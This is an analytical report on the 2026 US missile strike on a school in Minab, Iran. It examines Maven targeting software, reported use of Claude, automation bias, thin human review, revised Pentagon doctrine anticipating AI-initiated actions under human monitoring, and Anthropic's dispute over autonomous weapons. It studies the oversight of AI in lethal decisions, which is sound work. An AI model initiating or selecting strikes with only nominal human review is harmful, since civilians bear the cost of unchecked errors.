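On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Most of what is publicly known about the cause comes from a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times ran as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Its main sources are unnamed officials involved in an internal Pentagon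 inquiry. Many later stories repeat the same account, so they are not independent evidence for it.

The officials described a series of smaller failures. The school stood on land that had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound, and the military's records still classified it that way. Satellite images show that the school was separate from the base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

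In February the White House demanded an overwhelming opening attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The site went into Palantir's Maven Smart System with its old classification, and the system listed it among the recommended targets for the first day. Maven merges more than 150 data inputs into one picture for commanders. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, has said that in Iran Maven also identified the unit best placed to strike a target and generated courses of action.

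In earlier conflicts, staff had spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets. With Maven, much of that work took several minutes. Hegseth had meanwhile cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%, leaving Central Command, which ran the attack, with one person on its team instead of ten. Nobody on these teams reviewed the school. Such reviews were routine but not compulsory, and the Los Angeles Times story does not establish whether one would have raised any doubts.

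The officials' claim about AI is narrower than many headlines suggest. They say some staff at Central Command relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Nobody has explained why they expected this. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

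If the officials are right, staff made the error of omission seen in the automation experiments by taking the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound. But the experimental aid was supposed to announce events, whereas Maven may never have had the function staff were relying on. The failure would then lie in what people believed about the software, which could have worked as its makers intended.

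NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* attributes the whole disaster to overreliance on AI, while the officials cited by Bloomberg listed it as one cause among several. Accounts also differ on the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, which the military used with Maven. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) wrote in March that Claude does not directly create targets, though it works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Even if The Decoder is right, its report doesn't establish that Claude suggested the school.

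| Claim | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Military records wrongly listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard site | Officials in the inquiry say so, and satellite images support them |
| The target passed through Maven | Officials in the inquiry say so |
| Staff wrongly expected Maven to flag old intelligence | Officials in the inquiry say so; the report is unpublished |
| Maven's software malfunctioned | Not established; Palantir denies any evidence of it |
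| An AI system selected the school or decided to strike it | Not established |

The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* takes the same view on the last point. It also reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, says people kept final authority over what to attack and when.

*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites figures published in 2024 in which Maven was right about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. These figures are a poor guide to the school strike because they are at least two years old and nothing published so far suggests that image recognition mistook the school for something else. The wrong classification was in the records before the war began.

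### What the tests can and can't establish about Minab

People approved the strike that hit the school, so there was a human in the loop. It is harder to say whether their control was nominal, because the published facts are enough to apply only some of the four tests.

The case does worst on the evidence test. Anyone who compared the target with the main database would have found the same mistake in both, like the dispatcher who looks for the repair crew in the AI system's own records. The 2019 remarks were not in that database. Commercial satellite images provided independent evidence, which an approver with time and a reason to look could have found. NDTV also mentions a June *New York Times* report that targeting officials had used seven-year-old images in which the school was not visible. That is hard to reconcile with the football pitch in the 2018 image, and only the inquiry's report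 could explain which images the officials had and what they showed.

The drop from hours to minutes is in the time taken to prepare target lists. Nobody has published how long a lawyer or commander spent on the school. Planners had worked on the list before the day of over 1,000 strikes, and many people shared the work, so that total doesn't mean one person approved a target every 86 seconds. The rejection rate is unknown, as is how free people were to refuse.

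In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission reached the harsher conclusion that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. It did not rely on any claim about AI. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission found the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. The mission also found that American forces had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, whereas the officials in Bloomberg's account stressed the outdated classification. If the report of a commander put the school on the target list, a correct database entry might not have prevented the strike. The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's findings, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

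Responsibility is as unclear as the cause. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data in Maven, but that users of such tools often form an understanding that differs from the contract. Staff thought the software was checking the intelligence, while the supplier thought the government was. Elish's argument is a reason not to settle this by blaming the last officer who pressed "approve". Blaming "the AI" would also be a mistake, because it would protect the people who cut the review teams, set the deadline and left two databases unconnected.

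### The revised targeting doctrine

While the inquiry was under way, the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how American forces choose targets. It approved the new text in April 2026 without announcing it, and Bloomberg described it in June in a story carried by NDTV. A new chapter on the future describes an expected move from today's "human in the loop" systems to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In this report's terms, the person would move from in the loop to on the loop. The chapter adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

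The size of this change depends on what "actions" means. An AI system that starts a search for more satellite pictures while a person watches is fairly harmless. One that starts an attack would reverse the default, because the strike would go ahead unless an officer stopped it. It is unclear from the passages Bloomberg quoted which kind of action the drafters meant.

The doctrine also warns forces against over-relying on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix cautions that automation cannot replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for the law of war whatever tool they use. The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions but does not provide them.

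A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This is compatible with the doctrine, since the official was describing the present and the chapter is about the future. But it is a limited assurance, because the official didn't define "critical" and having a human in the loop means only that a person has a role in the procedure. By all published accounts, people had that role when the Minab strike went ahead.

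### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic supplied AI to the Pentagon's classified networks, including for operations in Iran, but clashed with the department over this question. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for "fully autonomous weapons" and that people should make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

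Both sides have serious arguments. A supplier knows its model's weaknesses better than a customer does, and it is hard to justify selling a product for a use in which the seller expects it to fail. The Pentagon can reply that elected governments and their laws should decide how a country fights, and that a company shouldn't be able to withdraw a tool mid-war when a general depends on it. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already requires testing and appropriate human judgment, but the government can change the directive, so a supplier may not want to rely on it.

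Of Anthropic's two conditions, the one about reliability concerns *e*, and a model that passed good enough tests would meet it. The one requiring a final human decision would have made no difference at Minab, where people did make the final decision. It rules out weapons that act alone but sets no standard for how well an officer must examine what a decision-support system recommends.

### Whether speed leaves more time for checks

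Those who favour more AI in targeting can reasonably reply that a machine might have caught the mistake at Minab. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that software could compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to disqualify it. These functions have already caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the work. Software could perhaps search every old database for every target in a week, which no staff can do.

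Suppose a list of 1,000 targets contains ten with outdated records, and reviewers have 100 hours to check it. Without help, they can spend six minutes on each target. If an automated check flags eight of the ten, along with 5% of the other 990, they can spend over an hour and a half on each of the roughly 58 flagged targets. That is enough time to order a new picture or call an analyst. If they recognise that all eight records are outdated, two targets with outdated records remain on the list. To do as well without the automated check, they would have to catch eight of the ten errors in six-minute reviews.

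Critics reply that headquarters rarely use the time they save for checking, and instead strike more targets or employ fewer reviewers. If the same software lets planners put 5,000 targets on the list, with the same share of outdated records, the check flags 40 of the 50 outdated records and misses ten, as many as the original list contained before anyone checked it. The number of wrong strikes therefore stays the same, even though the error rate has fallen by 80%. Reviewers would also have 288 flagged targets to examine in the same 100 hours, or about 21 minutes for each, so they would probably miss some of the 40 as well.

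An automated check can also weaken the human one, because an approver has even less reason to look closely at a target that has already passed. The staff at Central Command reportedly trusted a check that may not have existed, and they would trust a real one more. The software would then approve the two missed targets in the example, and so would an officer who relied on it.

Both arguments are sound within their limits, but they differ on what commanders do with the time the software saves. What happened at Central Command supports the critics, since targeting got faster while the team that looked for civilians shrank to one person. But the cut was a staffing decision, and another defence secretary could reverse it without removing Maven.

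The need for speed also varies between targets. In Bloomberg's report, Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, distinguished between targets that forces discover in combat and those they plan in advance, where haste is harder to excuse. A missile launcher may move while someone checks it, but a building will stay where it is. A surprise attack has a deadline for the operation as a whole, but planners can still take a doubtful building off the first day's list and strike it later if it turns out to be a headquarters. A sensible default would be to delay striking any fixed target that nobody has confirmed with recent evidence from outside the database.

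### The records that would decide

The dispute is unusually easy to settle in principle, because targeting software can log what its users do. Five kinds of record would go a long way:

| Record | Result that favours faster targeting | Result that suggests empty approval |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on each approval | Doubtful targets get more time than before | Doubtful and routine targets both get seconds |
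| Sources each approver opened | Recent pictures and reports from outside the main database | Only the software's summary |
| Rejections, compared with later findings | Approvers reject mostly targets that were wrong | Approvers reject almost nothing while audits keep finding errors |
| Test targets known to be wrong | Approvers stop most of them | Approvers pass most of them |
| Civilians harmed per strike on similar targets | Falls after the software arrives | Stays level or rises |

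Investigators independent of the force that carried out the strike should compile the last record, because a database that lists a school as a naval facility will also list the strike on it as a success. Reports should give both the total number of civilians harmed and the rate per strike, because the example of 5,000 targets shows that one can improve without the other.

The most useful record for Minab would be the school's target history in Maven. It could show whether a person or a program recommended the school as a first-day target, which warnings appeared, and who opened the file before the launch. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth what part AI had played in identifying the school. The Pentagon declined to answer publicly because the inquiry was still running.

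Lawmakers say that the general in charge of the inquiry submitted a first version of its report in April and that Central Command has held it since, according to Egypt Independent. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers meant to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest, while a Pentagon official said that the investigation was continuing. The House committee's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the final report within 30 days of completing it, but that period starts only when the Pentagon declares the investigation complete. The Senate's draft also seeks to compel the release of the Minab report and reports on other cases of civilian harm.
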